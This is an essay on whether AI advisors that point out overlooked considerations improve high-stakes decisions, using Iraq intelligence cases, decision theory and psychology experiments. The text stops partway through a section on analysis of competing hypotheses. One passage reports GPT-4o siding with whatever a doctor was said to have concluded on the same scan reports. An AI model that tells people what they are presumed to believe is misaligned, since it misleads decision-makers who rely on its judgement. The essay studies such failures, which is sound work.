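# Can AI advisors that point out overlooked considerations improve high-stakes decisions?

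## What an advisor that surfaces considerations does

An AI advisor that surfaces considerations reads the information a decision-maker has and points out what may be missing, such as a fact, a rival explanation, a risk or an objection. The person or committee responsible still makes the decision. In medicine, for example, a tool called AI Consult flags possible errors to clinicians during a visit. Intelligence agencies, strategists and governments have an interest in similar tools, since missing one point can do them serious harm. But much still has to go right after the advisor finds a missed point for the decision to improve.

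In January 2003, CIA officials reviewed a draft of President George W. Bush's State of the Union address that included a claim, credited to the British government, that Saddam Hussein had sought uranium in Africa. The CIA had its own reports on the subject, based on documents about a deal with Niger. It had had access to the documents since early October, but nobody there had checked whether they were genuine. One referred to a meeting on Wednesday, 7 July 2000, but that day was a Friday. The claim stayed in the speech. When the International Atomic Energy Agency received copies of the documents, its staff immediately concluded that they were forgeries. The CIA withdrew its reports in April, after the invasion of Iraq had begun.

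A consideration is a fact, possibility, risk or argument that bears on a decision without specifying what to decide. "7 July 2000 was a Friday" is a consideration. Anyone can check it with a calendar, and a careful official would then want to know what else was wrong with the file. "Take the line out" would be a recommendation, which names the option to choose or the answer to give. An advisor is an AI system that supplies considerations, now usually a language model (a system trained on text that writes answers, criticism and arguments on request). The decision-maker is the person or group who receives the considerations and chooses. Advisors also raise false warnings, which are considerations that are untrue, irrelevant or too weak to matter, such as a complaint about the typeface of a genuine letter.

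### Where a consideration becomes a recommendation

The distinction between raising considerations and recommending a decision is hard to maintain. If an advisor gives a board six true drawbacks of buying a company and says nothing about the alternatives, it hasn't made a recommendation, but the board will still read the list as advice against buying.

One experiment gives some idea of how strongly a selection of facts can steer people. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked students to pick the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Each candidate had a profile of 16 items. Candidate A's profile had eight good points and four bad ones, B's and C's had four of each, and the remaining items were neutral. Students were randomly assigned to read either the full profiles or a selection from them, apart from some reshuffling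 to fill the groups. Random assignment lets researchers attribute any later difference that is too large for chance to which version the students read.

Among students who read the full profiles, 67% preferred A. Other students read a selection that included all four of A's bad points but only two of its eight good ones, along with all of B's good points and one bad point. Of these students, 25% preferred A and 61% preferred B. Nobody had recommended B, every item came from the full profiles, and the instructions had warned students that their descriptions might be incomplete. Because the selection also made B look better, a list of drawbacks alone would probably have a smaller effect.

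An advisor can recommend a verdict through how it words a consideration, as well as through which considerations it selects. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to explain two opposite verdicts on the same scan report, from a patient with a suspected blood clot in the lung. Both explanations cited the same consideration, a small defect in one artery, but one called it "indicative of a pulmonary embolism" and the other said it "may not meet the threshold" for that diagnosis.

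However, a point can be forceful without being a recommendation. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" mostly settles whether to prescribe it, but the doctor can look up the allergy, find that the record is old and doubtful, and take that into account. If the advisor says only "prescribe something else," the doctor has nothing to check except the advisor's past record. Designers can keep an advisor closer to offering considerations by making it raise points about every option that remains and leave out verdicts, though this makes the list longer.

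### Other jobs that language models do in decisions

Most research on language models in decision-making has used them for something other than pointing out overlooked considerations. Chappidi and colleagues reviewed 113 papers published between 2023 and 2025, most commonly in medicine, and sorted what the models did into 17 roles. In some roles, the model gives the answer. For example, researchers tell it that it is a radiologist and ask for a diagnosis, have it predict an outcome from a patient's data, or ask it for a second opinion. In other roles, it explains another system's prediction, checks facts, applies a guideline or tidies data.

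Four of the review's roles come close to an advisor that surfaces considerations. A model offering "alternative perspectives" brings up information or options that the user has neglected. One offering a "counterargument" argues for the next most likely answer, so the user usually has to commit to an answer first. The "implicit reasoner" sets out what is relevant to the question but is explicitly instructed not to decide it, and the "minority opinion" role gives weight to views that few people in a group hold. The review's table assigns 24 of the 113 papers to at least one of these four roles, but only two to the implicit reasoner, which excludes recommendations most strictly. In one of those two papers, users who had to work out the answer from the model's hints often discarded the advice entirely.

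Chappidi and colleagues also place the roles on a scale from human to AI control. The judge and the model in a doctor's persona are near the end where the AI in effect decides, and the implicit reasoner is near the human end. Of the 113 papers, 48 combined two or more roles, and 12 of those included alternative perspectives, so a user may well get the overlooked points and a verdict from the same tool. The verdict can also depend on what the AI is told the doctor found. The researchers asked GPT-4o for a second opinion on 100 scan reports, telling it first that a doctor had found a clot and then, separately, that a doctor had found none. It agreed with the doctor both times on six of the reports.

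### Three ways to overlook a point

How much an advisor can help depends on why a consideration was left out of the decision. Nobody may have thought of it, a colleague may have known it but never mentioned it, or people may have discussed it and decided it did not matter.

The wrong weekday in the Niger file is close to the best case for an advisor. The error was in a document the agency could read, nobody had checked, and finding it took no judgement. A rare disease that no doctor on the ward has seen is a similar case, except that the advisor would draw on general medical knowledge instead of the file. An advisor can't supply information that is out of its reach. It could not have learned what was inside an Iraqi warehouse by reading, however carefully, though it might have pointed out that nobody else had seen inside either.

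Stasser and Titus studied what happens when one member of a group knows something the others never hear. Students read descriptions of the candidates, then met in groups of four to choose one. In some groups, every member had the full profiles. In the others, each member had only part of the information, but the four together had all of it, so a thorough discussion would have shown that candidate A was the strongest. Psychologists now call this arrangement a hidden profile. Of the 18 groups with full information, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided information that reached a decision.

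Where the selections favoured B, discussion made things slightly worse, raising support for B from 61% to 75%. Stasser and Titus explain this partly by noting that a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each member mentions any given fact with a probability of 0.3, say, a fact known to all four comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 0.76, compared with 0.3 for a fact known to one. People also argue for what they already prefer. All seven of the divided groups that chose A had at least two members who favoured A before the discussion.

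Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, list further causes from the literature, including information overload and a memory that favours one's first choice. Discussing the private facts does seem to be what matters for the decision. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award, and decision quality depended only on how much of the unshared information the members discussed.

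The participants in Stasser and Titus's study were students with nothing at stake, and the study defined the "best" candidate as the one the pooled facts favoured. Still, it looks like software could fix this failure if it can see everyone's notes. One system in the review by Chappidi and colleagues privately takes a dissenter's view and presents it to the group as the AI's own. The hard part is access, because a government that compartmentalises its secrets may not let the advisor see the missing fact.

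### Curveball

An advisor has the most trouble with points that people already know and discount, as the case of "Curveball" shows. Prados (2007), in *The CURVEBALL Affair*, reconstructs it from declassified records, official inquiries and memoirs. Curveball, an Iraqi whom CBS News identified as Rafid Ahmed Alwan, arrived in Munich in November 1999, asked for asylum, and told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile plants for making biological weapons. The Germans passed his reports to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which passed them to the CIA, but the Germans didn't let any CIA officer question him. The one American who had met him came away with doubts. On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had the mobile plants, with Curveball as the main source. Curveball had made the story up, and American investigators found no such plants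 after the invasion.

Many people had doubts about Curveball. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European operations, says that a German official warned him privately in the autumn of 2002. His aide Margaret Henoch described her concerns in an email that December, and a meeting between the doubters and the agency's weapons analysts ended in deadlock. The analysts had already used Curveball's reports in a major estimate that October and by then, as Prados puts it, had a stake in his truthfulness. They also knew of satellite pictures that showed a wall across the path his trailers supposedly took, but they reasoned that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites.

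Those analysts had already heard that the source might be lying and that there was a wall in the way, and they had an answer to each point, so an advisor that raised either one would have told them nothing new. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) announces a US programme to build AI that shows analysts evidence they have not considered. It cites Curveball as an example of what the programme is meant to prevent, but the analysts in that case had considered much of the damning evidence.

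Powell, by contrast, never heard the doubts, though he had spent days at CIA headquarters checking his speech item by item. Drumheller says that he warned both George Tenet, the director, and Tenet's deputy, John McLaughlin; both men deny it. Either way, other people knew of the doubts that the analysts had discounted and did not share them with Powell. An advisor with access to Henoch's email could have told him. Even one that saw only the draft speech, which said that "other sources" corroborated the defector, could have asked how much each source had supplied. Curveball had supplied about a hundred reports on the mobile plants and the other sources one apiece. People who have already made up their minds may not have an answer to a count like that, and presenting it is perhaps the most an advisor can do about a point they have discounted.

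### Warnings that arrive and fail

The political scientist Richard Betts (1978) argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that the major intelligence failures came mainly from the psychology of leaders, who "often hear but dismiss correct estimates", and much less from analysts missing relevant data. Before the October 1973 war in the Middle East, for example, officials disregarded the warning signs because finished assessments played down the chance of war. His notes also cite the diplomat George Ball's October 1964 memorandum on Vietnam, which a magazine later reprinted as "The Prophecy the President Rejected".

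Leaders who dismiss warnings are not necessarily foolish. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year worriers came to him predicting war, and every year he said they were wrong. "I was only wrong twice," he reputedly said. That is an excellent forecasting record, but the two misses were the world wars. Leaders also have little time to consider warnings. Betts recalls that even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, he never managed to read all the analyses relevant to his own work. He expected little of the standard remedies, including devil's advocates, because they either take time that leaders lack or create new problems while solving old ones.

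Betts continued to hold this view. Dujmovic (2007), in a review of Betts's later book *Enemies of Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that failures "occur more often at the consuming than the producing end of intelligence". The review appeared in the CIA's own journal, whose readers produce intelligence and so had reason to welcome this conclusion.

The Iraq cases only partly fit Betts's argument. Powell was looking for weak points, and nobody told him the most important one. The problem with the Niger file was more that it went unread than that the president judged badly. Betts also reasons largely from disasters, which can't show how often leaders were right to dismiss a warning. But if he is even partly right, an advisor could find every missing point and change very little. Betts did see some use in a permanent challenger. His later book proposes that every major estimate include the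 views of a generalist who argues that things are about to change.

### Five conditions

For an advisor to improve a decision, five things have to be true, and the cases so far show how each can fail.

1. Something that matters is missing from the decision-maker's view, and the advisor can find it. The Niger date passes easily. Curveball's lies were harder, since the Germans kept him away from the CIA.
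2. The advisor finds it without burying it in false warnings. Betts tells how Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility after the attack he had thought likely in May 1973 did not come. When he was right that October, he could no longer sway his colleagues.
3. The decision-maker accepts the good points and rejects the bad ones. Betts worried about leaders who reject too much. With software there is also the opposite danger, automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output, or its silence, without enough checking.
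4. The accepted points get the right weight. Stasser and Titus's students read nothing but genuine items about the candidates, and the selection still carried most of them to the weaker one.
5. The changed decision brings better results. Without the uranium line the State of the Union address would have been more accurate. It is far from clear that anything else would have gone differently.

All five conditions must hold for the advice to help, so even a moderate chance of failure at each one adds up. If each held four times in five, independently of the others, all five would hold about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In the remaining cases the advice can do harm, because a decision-maker who was right to begin with can accept a false warning and switch to something worse.

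## Why more considerations should help, and where the argument fails

An ideal reasoner would not run this risk, at least on average. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved in a three-page note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, that a perfectly rational person never expects to do worse by looking at free information before choosing, and often expects to do better. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw. If real decision-makers met the theorem's premises, they could consult every free advisor and ignore whatever turned out to be useless.

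Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Someone who knows only who will ride a horse can correctly work out its chances of winning from that fact, and someone who knows much more can also work them out correctly. Ayer asked why the second figure is better. Good answered that people who act on it can expect to do better. One objection is that his proof concerns gathering new evidence, while Ayer had asked about evidence already in hand. Good replied that evidence in hand is like a record, and that consulting a record is also an observation. The CIA had access to the Niger documents for months, and on Good's argument it had every reason to look at the dates.

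### The theorem and its proof

Suppose a person must choose one act, a, from a fixed list. How well each act turns out depends on which of several hypotheses, h, is true. Write u(a,h) for the utility of the act (how much the person values the result) if h is true, and P(h) for the probability the person gives to h. Before choosing, the person can receive one message, m, from a known set of possible messages. P(h|m) is the probability of h once m has arrived. Good's inequality is:

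Σₘ P(m) × maxₐ Σₕ P(h|m) u(a,h) ≥ maxₐ Σₕ P(h) u(a,h)

The left side is the expected utility of waiting for the message and then choosing the best act given that message, averaged over all possible messages. The right side is the expected utility of choosing the best act now.

To prove it, let a* be the best act without any message. The person can still choose a* after every message, so the act they choose has at least as high an expected utility, given that message, as a* has. The left side is therefore at least as large as the expected utility of a* after each message, averaged over the messages. Because the probabilities P(h|m), weighted by P(m), add up to P(h), that average equals the expected utility of a* before any message, which is the right side.

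In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the reasoner to a government that can set a different tax regime in each American state. The government could still set the same regime everywhere, so having the choice can't lower the nation's total income.

The two sides are often equal. The left side is larger only if there is some chance of a message after which a* is no longer the best act (Pettigrew 2024, *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*). An ideal reasoner gains nothing from an advisor whose points could never change the choice, even if those points are true and interesting.

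### Launch or delay

False warnings can greatly affect how useful an advisor is, as an invented example shows. A plan has a 10% chance of being flawed. Launching it yields 20 if it is sound and −100 if it is flawed, and delaying yields 0. Without advice, the expected value of launching is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8, so an ideal reasoner launches.

Now add an advisor that warns about 60% of flawed plans and also, wrongly, about 10% of sound ones. Cases then divide as follows.

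| | Plan is sound | Plan is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 9% | 6% |
| No warning | 81% | 4% |

After a warning, the chance of a flaw is 6 in 15, or 40%. Launching would then be worth 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 100 = −28, so the reasoner delays. Without a warning, the reasoner launches. On average, this policy is worth 0.81 × 20 − 0.04 × 100 = 12.2, which is 4.2 more than launching without advice. The delays avoid a loss of 100 in 6% of cases, which saves 6, and give up a gain of 20 in 9% of cases, which loses 1.8. A perfect advisor would add 10 to the value of launching without advice.

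Suppose instead that the advisor warns about half of all sound plans. Sound plans with a warning then make up 45% of all cases and flawed plans with a warning make up 6%, so a warning raises the chance of a flaw only from 10% to about 12%. Launching after a warning is still worth about 5.9, so the reasoner launches with or without a warning, and the advisor adds nothing. Someone who obeyed every warning would do worse with the advisor than without it. Delay becomes the better choice only when the chance of a flaw exceeds one in six. With a 60% catch rate, a warning raises the chance that high only if the advisor wrongly warns about fewer than a third of sound plans.

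The noisy advisor can still be useful for a different decision. If a flawed launch had a payoff of −200, launching without advice would be worth −2 on average, and the reasoner would delay. The absence of a warning would then be just enough to justify launching, and the advisor would add 1 on average. An advisor's value therefore depends on the stakes and on what the decision-maker would have done without it, as well as on its error rates.

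### What the theorem takes for granted

Even for an ideal reasoner, a true consideration can make a particular decision worse. In an example of Pettigrew's, someone thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 whatever the weather. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, or 7 on average, so this person would stay in. Then they learn, correctly, that it isn't raining. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so they go out, and if the day is windy they get 6 instead of 8. Finding out whether it is raining is still a good policy, though a reviewer who looked only at the windy day would miss this. The policy gives 14 on sunny days, 6 on windy ones and 8 on rainy ones, an average of about 9.3, compared with 8 for always staying in.

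These averages use the person's own probabilities. Ahmed and Salow imagine a gambler who can hear a free tip about a horse. Even if the tipster is unreliable, a gambler who has an opinion about how reliable the tipster is can expect, by their own probabilities, to gain or at least not to lose. If that opinion is badly wrong, the gambler may lose money on every tip and the theorem will still be true. This is a large gap in the case of a new AI advisor, because people who start using one have little basis for any opinion about how often it raises false warnings.

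For the argument to hold, the information must also take no time, attention or money to obtain and use. This was not true for Betts's overloaded officials. In the launch example, the advice can be worth at most 4.2, and the time and attention needed to read a long enough list of points could outweigh that. The search for information must not change the facts that matter either. A finance ministry that asks whether a bank is solvent could start a run on it if the question leaks.

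A less obvious premise is that the messages are true and that exactly one of them fits each way the world might be. Ahmed and Salow use the example of a clock to show what can go wrong otherwise. The clock has 60 positions, no markings and a single hand, and a glance tells the viewer where the hand is only to within one place. The viewer may buy a bet that the position is odd or a bet that it is even. Each costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Before looking, the viewer gives each bet a 50% chance of winning, so neither is worth buying. If the hand is at 53, a glance narrows the position to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so the viewer buys the bet on even and loses. When the hand is on an even number, the viewer buys the bet on odd and also loses, so looking guarantees a loss.

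A viewer who knew exactly what the glance had ruled out could work out that the hand was in the middle of the remaining range. The example depends on the glance being too rough to give the viewer that knowledge, and some philosophers reply that people can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow propose making the act depend on the answer to a question, as a safer principle than looking before leaping. A board could follow it by deciding, before consulting an advisor, which findings would lead it to delay.

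### Possibilities nobody had listed

Good's reasoner begins with a complete list of hypotheses and messages, but people most want an advisor to supply the hypothesis missing from their list. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out. The bowls bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. It had not occurred to the doctors that the bowls could spread the disease, so they had no probability to update.

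The Panama story comes from Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, two economists who proposed a rule for such cases. In ordinary Bayesian learning, a person who rules out one possibility shares its probability among the others in proportion to what they already had. Karni and Vierø run this backwards. When a new possibility appears, each of the old ones gives up the same proportion of its probability to make room. The ratio between any two incompatible old possibilities, A and B, therefore stays the same:

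P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

Here P⁺ is the person's probability after becoming aware of the new possibility. Suppose an investigator thinks a warehouse fire was caused by an electrical fault (60%) or arson (40%), and an advisor mentions lightning. If the investigator gives lightning 10%, the fault drops to 54% and arson to 36%, so the ratio between them is still three to two. The formula doesn't determine whether lightning should get 1%, 10% or 50%. The advisor would help the investigator more by also saying how many warehouse fires lightning causes.

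Steele and Stefánsson object in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that becoming aware of a new possibility can change the relative probabilities of the old ones. In their example, someone sees their partner enter their best friend's house on an evening when she was supposed to be working late, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Then another friend points out that the two might be planning a surprise birthday party. An affair should now seem less likely relative to the two simply being good friends, but the rule would keep the ratio of those probabilities fixed.

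A defender could split the episode into two steps, so that the person first becomes aware of the party with all ratios intact and then learns something that shifts them. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing happens between the steps that the person could learn from. They seem right, at least about advisors. Much of an advisor's value lies in offering an innocent explanation for a suspicious fact, or a sinister one for an innocent-looking fact, and an analyst who held the old ratios fixed would lose that value.

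*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) presents a harder problem with two cases. In one, a guest in a flat hears singing from the shower and thinks it equally likely to be the landlord or Bob, the tenant. The guest then realises that there might be a second tenant. The landlord and Bob should stay equally likely, so both lose some probability, and the chance that the singer is a tenant goes up. In the other, someone about to see a fair coin tossed believes that the tails side always shows a lion, then realises that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads should stay at 50%, and all of the probability for Stonehenge should come from the lion.

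The two cases have the same form. Each starts with two possibilities at 50%, and the second turns out to have another version. Yet the right response differs, so Mahtani doubts that any formal restriction could rescue the rule. She thinks people already have attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered. A first-time visitor would hardly be surprised by a second tenant, whereas an old friend of the household would be astonished, and that background guides how each should adjust their probabilities.

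If an advisor tells a general staff that a known enemy could attack by a second road, this mostly changes where the attack might come from, and need not make an attack much more likely. If the advisor names a second country that might attack, the total risk does go up. An advisor that says only "you have not considered X" leaves the staff to work out whether X is a new danger or a new version of an old one, which the advisor could easily tell them.

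Philosophers have not settled on a replacement rule for how probabilities should change when someone becomes aware of something new. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to Mahtani by distinguishing two stages, in which a person first revises what they are aware of and then extends their beliefs to cover it. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that orthodox Bayesian theory is adequate because becoming aware means drawing finer distinctions. Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, writes that his field has no satisfactory account of when and how probabilities should change.

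In *Revising Beliefs in Light of the Unforeseen*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues report experiments in which participants encountered events they had not foreseen. When the new situation kept elements of the old one, participants did not systematically depart from Karni and Vierø's rule. When the whole regime might have changed, they eventually replaced their old model with a completely different one, according to the published version, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025). A single overlooked possibility can therefore unsettle far more than the point it concerns, even if replacing the model seems sensible.

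We can still calculate the value of becoming aware of something if we assume that the person then reasons perfectly. Quiggin (2013) does this in *The value of information and the value of awareness* for someone choosing among options whose income depends on circumstances. As a simple numerical example, suppose a farmer's years are equally likely to be wet or dry. Wet-year crops earn 10 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, while dry-year crops do the reverse. A farmer unaware of drought grows only wet-year crops and averages 5. If a mixed planting earns 8 whatever the weather, becoming aware of drought is worth 3, and a perfect forecast is then worth another 2. If the mixed planting earns only 6, awareness is worth 1 and the forecast 4.

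In Quiggin's model, the value of learning that a danger exists and the value of evidence about whether it will happen always add up to the same total, 5 in this example, so the more one is worth, the less the other is. An advisor that points out an unconsidered danger helps most when a precaution with little downside would protect against it. When the decision-maker has to commit one way or the other, knowing that the danger exists helps little without evidence about whether it will happen.

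### What people do with a list of possibilities

The argument so far assumes that people weigh a point correctly once they are aware of it. Psychologists have found that the way a possibility appears on a list affects how much weight people give it, and that people are poor at noticing what a list leaves out.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. It had branches for the battery, the starting system, fuel, ignition, other engine trouble and vandalism, plus one for "all other problems". People estimated how often each was to blame, and those who saw the full tree gave the last branch about 8%. Others saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, ignition and vandalism. The first group had given those three a total of about 39%, so "all other problems" should have risen to about 47%, but it rose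 only to 14%. Most of the missing probability went to the branches that people could still see. Experienced mechanics were also insensitive to the omissions.

This is good evidence that decision-makers need someone to point out the missing branches, but an advisor's list can create the same problem. Once an advisor has listed seven risks, an eighth is nearly as easy to overlook as the pruned branches were. If the advisor adds "and other problems" at the bottom, readers are unlikely to give that line enough weight.

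Tversky and Koehler (1994) developed a general account of such judgments in *Support Theory*. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, s, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true and not its rival B is:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If a broad description A covers two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂, listing them usually adds support, so s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂). This produces the unpacking effect, in which people give a possibility more total probability when they see its parts separately. In one of Tversky and Koehler's studies, students estimated a 32% chance that a random death was due to "unnatural causes", but their estimates for accident, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53%. Researchers have since measured the effect in intelligence analysts.

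In the launch example, a short list of possible flaws may be enough to change the decision. Suppose the support for the plan being sound is 90 and the support for "some flaw" is 10, so the judged probability of a flaw is 10%, which is correct. An advisor then lists five ways the plan could be flawed, all of them real and none new to an expert. If the list doubles the support for a flaw to 20, the judged probability rises to 20/110, or about 18%. This is above the one-in-six threshold, so the decision-maker delays a plan that was worth launching.

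The true chance of a flaw may instead have been 18%, and people underestimated it because "some flaw" brought nothing specific to mind. The unpacking effect shows that the two descriptions produce inconsistent judgments, but finding out which is closer to the truth takes outside evidence, such as how often similar plans have failed. Listing ways the plan could succeed alongside ways it could fail would keep the advisor from pushing in only one direction, though the two lists might inflate people's estimates by different amounts.

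Irrelevant points pose nearly the opposite danger. An ideal reasoner wouldn't change any probability after reading an irrelevant message. In *The Dilution Effect*, Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) asked people to make predictions about individuals from short descriptions. Some descriptions contained only details that earlier raters had found useful for the prediction. Others mixed the same details with ones the raters had found useless. People who read the mixture made much less extreme predictions, as though the useless details were mild evidence against the useful ones. Nisbett and colleagues suggest that people judge by resemblance. For example, a man with several alarming traits looks like a typical child abuser, but he looks less like one after the reader learns something ordinary about his life, even if it is just as common among abusers as among other people.

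An advisor that adds nine weak objections to a serious one may therefore lead readers to give the serious one less weight. This harm is separate from the extra reading time and from the risk that someone acts on a weak objection. Designers can't rely on readers to avoid it by skipping the weak objections, because readers have to read an objection to know that it is worth skipping.

### Considering the opposite

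Experiments in which people find the missing considerations themselves have had better results. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) recruited supporters and opponents of the death penalty and had them read two studies, one finding that it deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. Earlier work had shown that such people criticize the study they dislike, accept the other, and end up more convinced of what they already believed. Telling one group to be objective and unbiased made no real difference. But the bias largely disappeared in another group, who had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

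The instruction gave participants a specific question to ask about the facts they already had on the death penalty, and no new facts. An advisor could easily do the same for analysts. It could ask those who dismissed the wall in the satellite pictures as a trick whether they would have said the same of a clear path for Curveball's trailers.

But more of this thinking is not always better. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, studied hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as having been predictable after learning how it turned out. Participants read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas and learned the outcome. Some then listed two ways the war could have ended differently, and others had to list ten. Thinking of ten was hard, and those who tried found the actual outcome more inevitable than those who listed two. They apparently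 took the difficulty as a sign that there weren't many alternatives. Furrowing one's brow also makes a task feel harder, and in a second experiment, participants who did this while listing alternatives showed more hindsight bias too.

A language model can list ten alternatives in seconds, so one might expect it to remove this limit. Older work with people offers some support. In *Subjective Experience Versus Content of Information*, Wänke, Bless and Biller (1996) had some participants write arguments about public transport and others read those arguments. Writers were less persuaded when they produced many arguments than when they produced a few. Readers, who were spared the effort of producing the arguments, did not show this effect. People who use an AI advisor are in the readers' position, so the mistake that Sanna and colleagues found should be much rarer among them.

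But the difficulty of finding objections to a plan is sometimes evidence that the plan is sound. If a hostile expert spends a week on a plan and finds no objections, the plan is probably good. When a machine can produce ten fluent objections to any plan, its producing ten is almost no evidence about whether a particular plan is flawed. In terms of the launch example, the advisor warns about every sound plan as well as every flawed one. Its users need some other way to tell strong objections from weak ones, such as a fact they can check or a record of how often similar objections proved right.

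Someone also has to judge the considerations. Lord and colleagues' participants applied the test to the evidence themselves, whereas a person who reads an AI's finished list can accept or reject it without reconsidering anything. The AI probably does remove the limit that Sanna and colleagues identified, but the person still has to weigh ten alternatives instead of two, which is harder, and the longer list brings risks of unpacking and dilution.

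### When someone else chooses what to mention

The last premise to test is that the source of the information has no motive for sharing it. In the earlier example, a person thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely and would rather stay in. Now their only source of news is a kite seller who never lies. On windy days, when kites sell, she says that it isn't raining. On sunny and rainy days, she says nothing.

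If the listener takes her remark at face value, sun and wind seem equally likely and going out looks worth 10, so the listener goes out and gets 6. On the other days they hear nothing, stay in and get 8. The average is about 7.3, worse than the 8 they would get by always ignoring her. Everything she said was true, and the listener drew the correct inference from her words but ignored why she said them. Someone who knew her habits would have understood "it isn't raining" as "it is windy" and stayed at home.

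This breaks the same premise as the unmarked clock example. To the naive listener, a windy day is consistent with the seller either making the remark or staying silent, so the messages do not divide up the possibilities as the theorem requires. A listener who knows under what conditions the seller speaks can divide them up correctly, and Good's guarantee then holds again. Users of an AI advisor would similarly need to know which points it looks for, which it drops, and what it would have done if the plan had been sound.

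In the model in *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981), a buyer who knows that a seller has evidence about a product assumes the worst if the seller withholds it, so sellers have a reason to reveal everything but the very worst news. They have this reason only if the buyer knows that there is something to withhold. For example, a home buyer who has never heard of asbestos won't wonder why the surveyor's report leaves it out.

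People can also raise a new possibility for strategic reasons. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) models a principal who offers an agent a menu of contracts and may learn from the agent about possibilities she had not considered. If she followed reverse Bayesianism and kept the relative probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged, her beliefs might make no sense given what the agent stood to gain by speaking. The model therefore preserves those ratios only among the possibilities she still cannot rule out. An AI advisor may have no such interest in the outcome, but its developer or whoever wrote its instructions could. A decision-maker who first hears of a risk from the advisor is also badly placed to notice which other risks it has left out.

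## Aids to intelligence analysis and their effect on accuracy

Intelligence agencies were looking for ways to alert analysts to overlooked points long before language models existed. Their main method has been the structured analytic technique, a step-by-step procedure for laying out assumptions, hypotheses and evidence. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, and others introduced these techniques, which were optional for years. After the attacks of September 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq exposed serious intelligence failures, a 2004 US law required agencies to use them. They became a standard part of training courses, and Britain and other countries made similar reforms.

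Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, complain that intelligence agencies adopted most of their analytic techniques because they looked sensible, and made little effort to test them. Two of the three researchers had worked with the people who teach these methods, and repeatedly encountered the view that analysts had nothing to lose by using them. The experiments that do exist are also relevant to AI advisors, because a procedure that makes people write down rival explanations and contrary evidence has them do much of what an advisor would do for them.

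### How the analysis of competing hypotheses works

Heuer designed the best-known technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), to stop analysts from settling on one explanation and then collecting support for it. In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he called it a "surprisingly effective, proven process" and recommended it for controversial issues, partly because it leaves an audit trail.

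The analyst lists all the possible hypotheses and the significant evidence, then draws a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Working across one row at a time, the analyst rates how consistent the item is with each hypothesis, from 2 (highly consistent) through 0 (neutral or not applicable) to −2 (highly inconsistent). The analyst then removes items that fit every hypothesis equally well, because they can't help to choose between them. Next, the analyst adds up only the negative ratings in each column, and the hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first. Finally, the analyst checks whether the ranking would change if a few critical items were interpreted differently, reports the conclusions, and lists future events to watch for.

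Mandel and colleagues use a small example to show what is odd about the scoring.

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Item 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Item 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Item 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Item 5 | −2 | −1 |
| ACH score | −2 | −1 |

If hypothesis A has four strong points in its favour and one strong point against it, and hypothesis B has almost no evidence for or against it, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) ranks B first because it counts only the evidence against each hypothesis.

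Bayes's rule, the standard way to update probabilities on evidence, counts support as well as opposition. If the five items, e₁ to e₅, are independent of one another under each hypothesis, it gives:

P(A|e₁…e₅) / P(B|e₁…e₅) = P(A)/P(B) × P(e₁|A)/P(e₁|B) × … × P(e₅|A)/P(e₅|B)

To apply this to the table, suppose the ratings from 2 down to −2 mean that an item had a 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% or 10% chance of turning up if the hypothesis were true. The probability of all five items together is then 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.066, under A and 0.5³ × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 0.026, under B. If A and B were equally likely at the start, A is now two and a half times as likely as B, so ACH wrongly ranks B above A.

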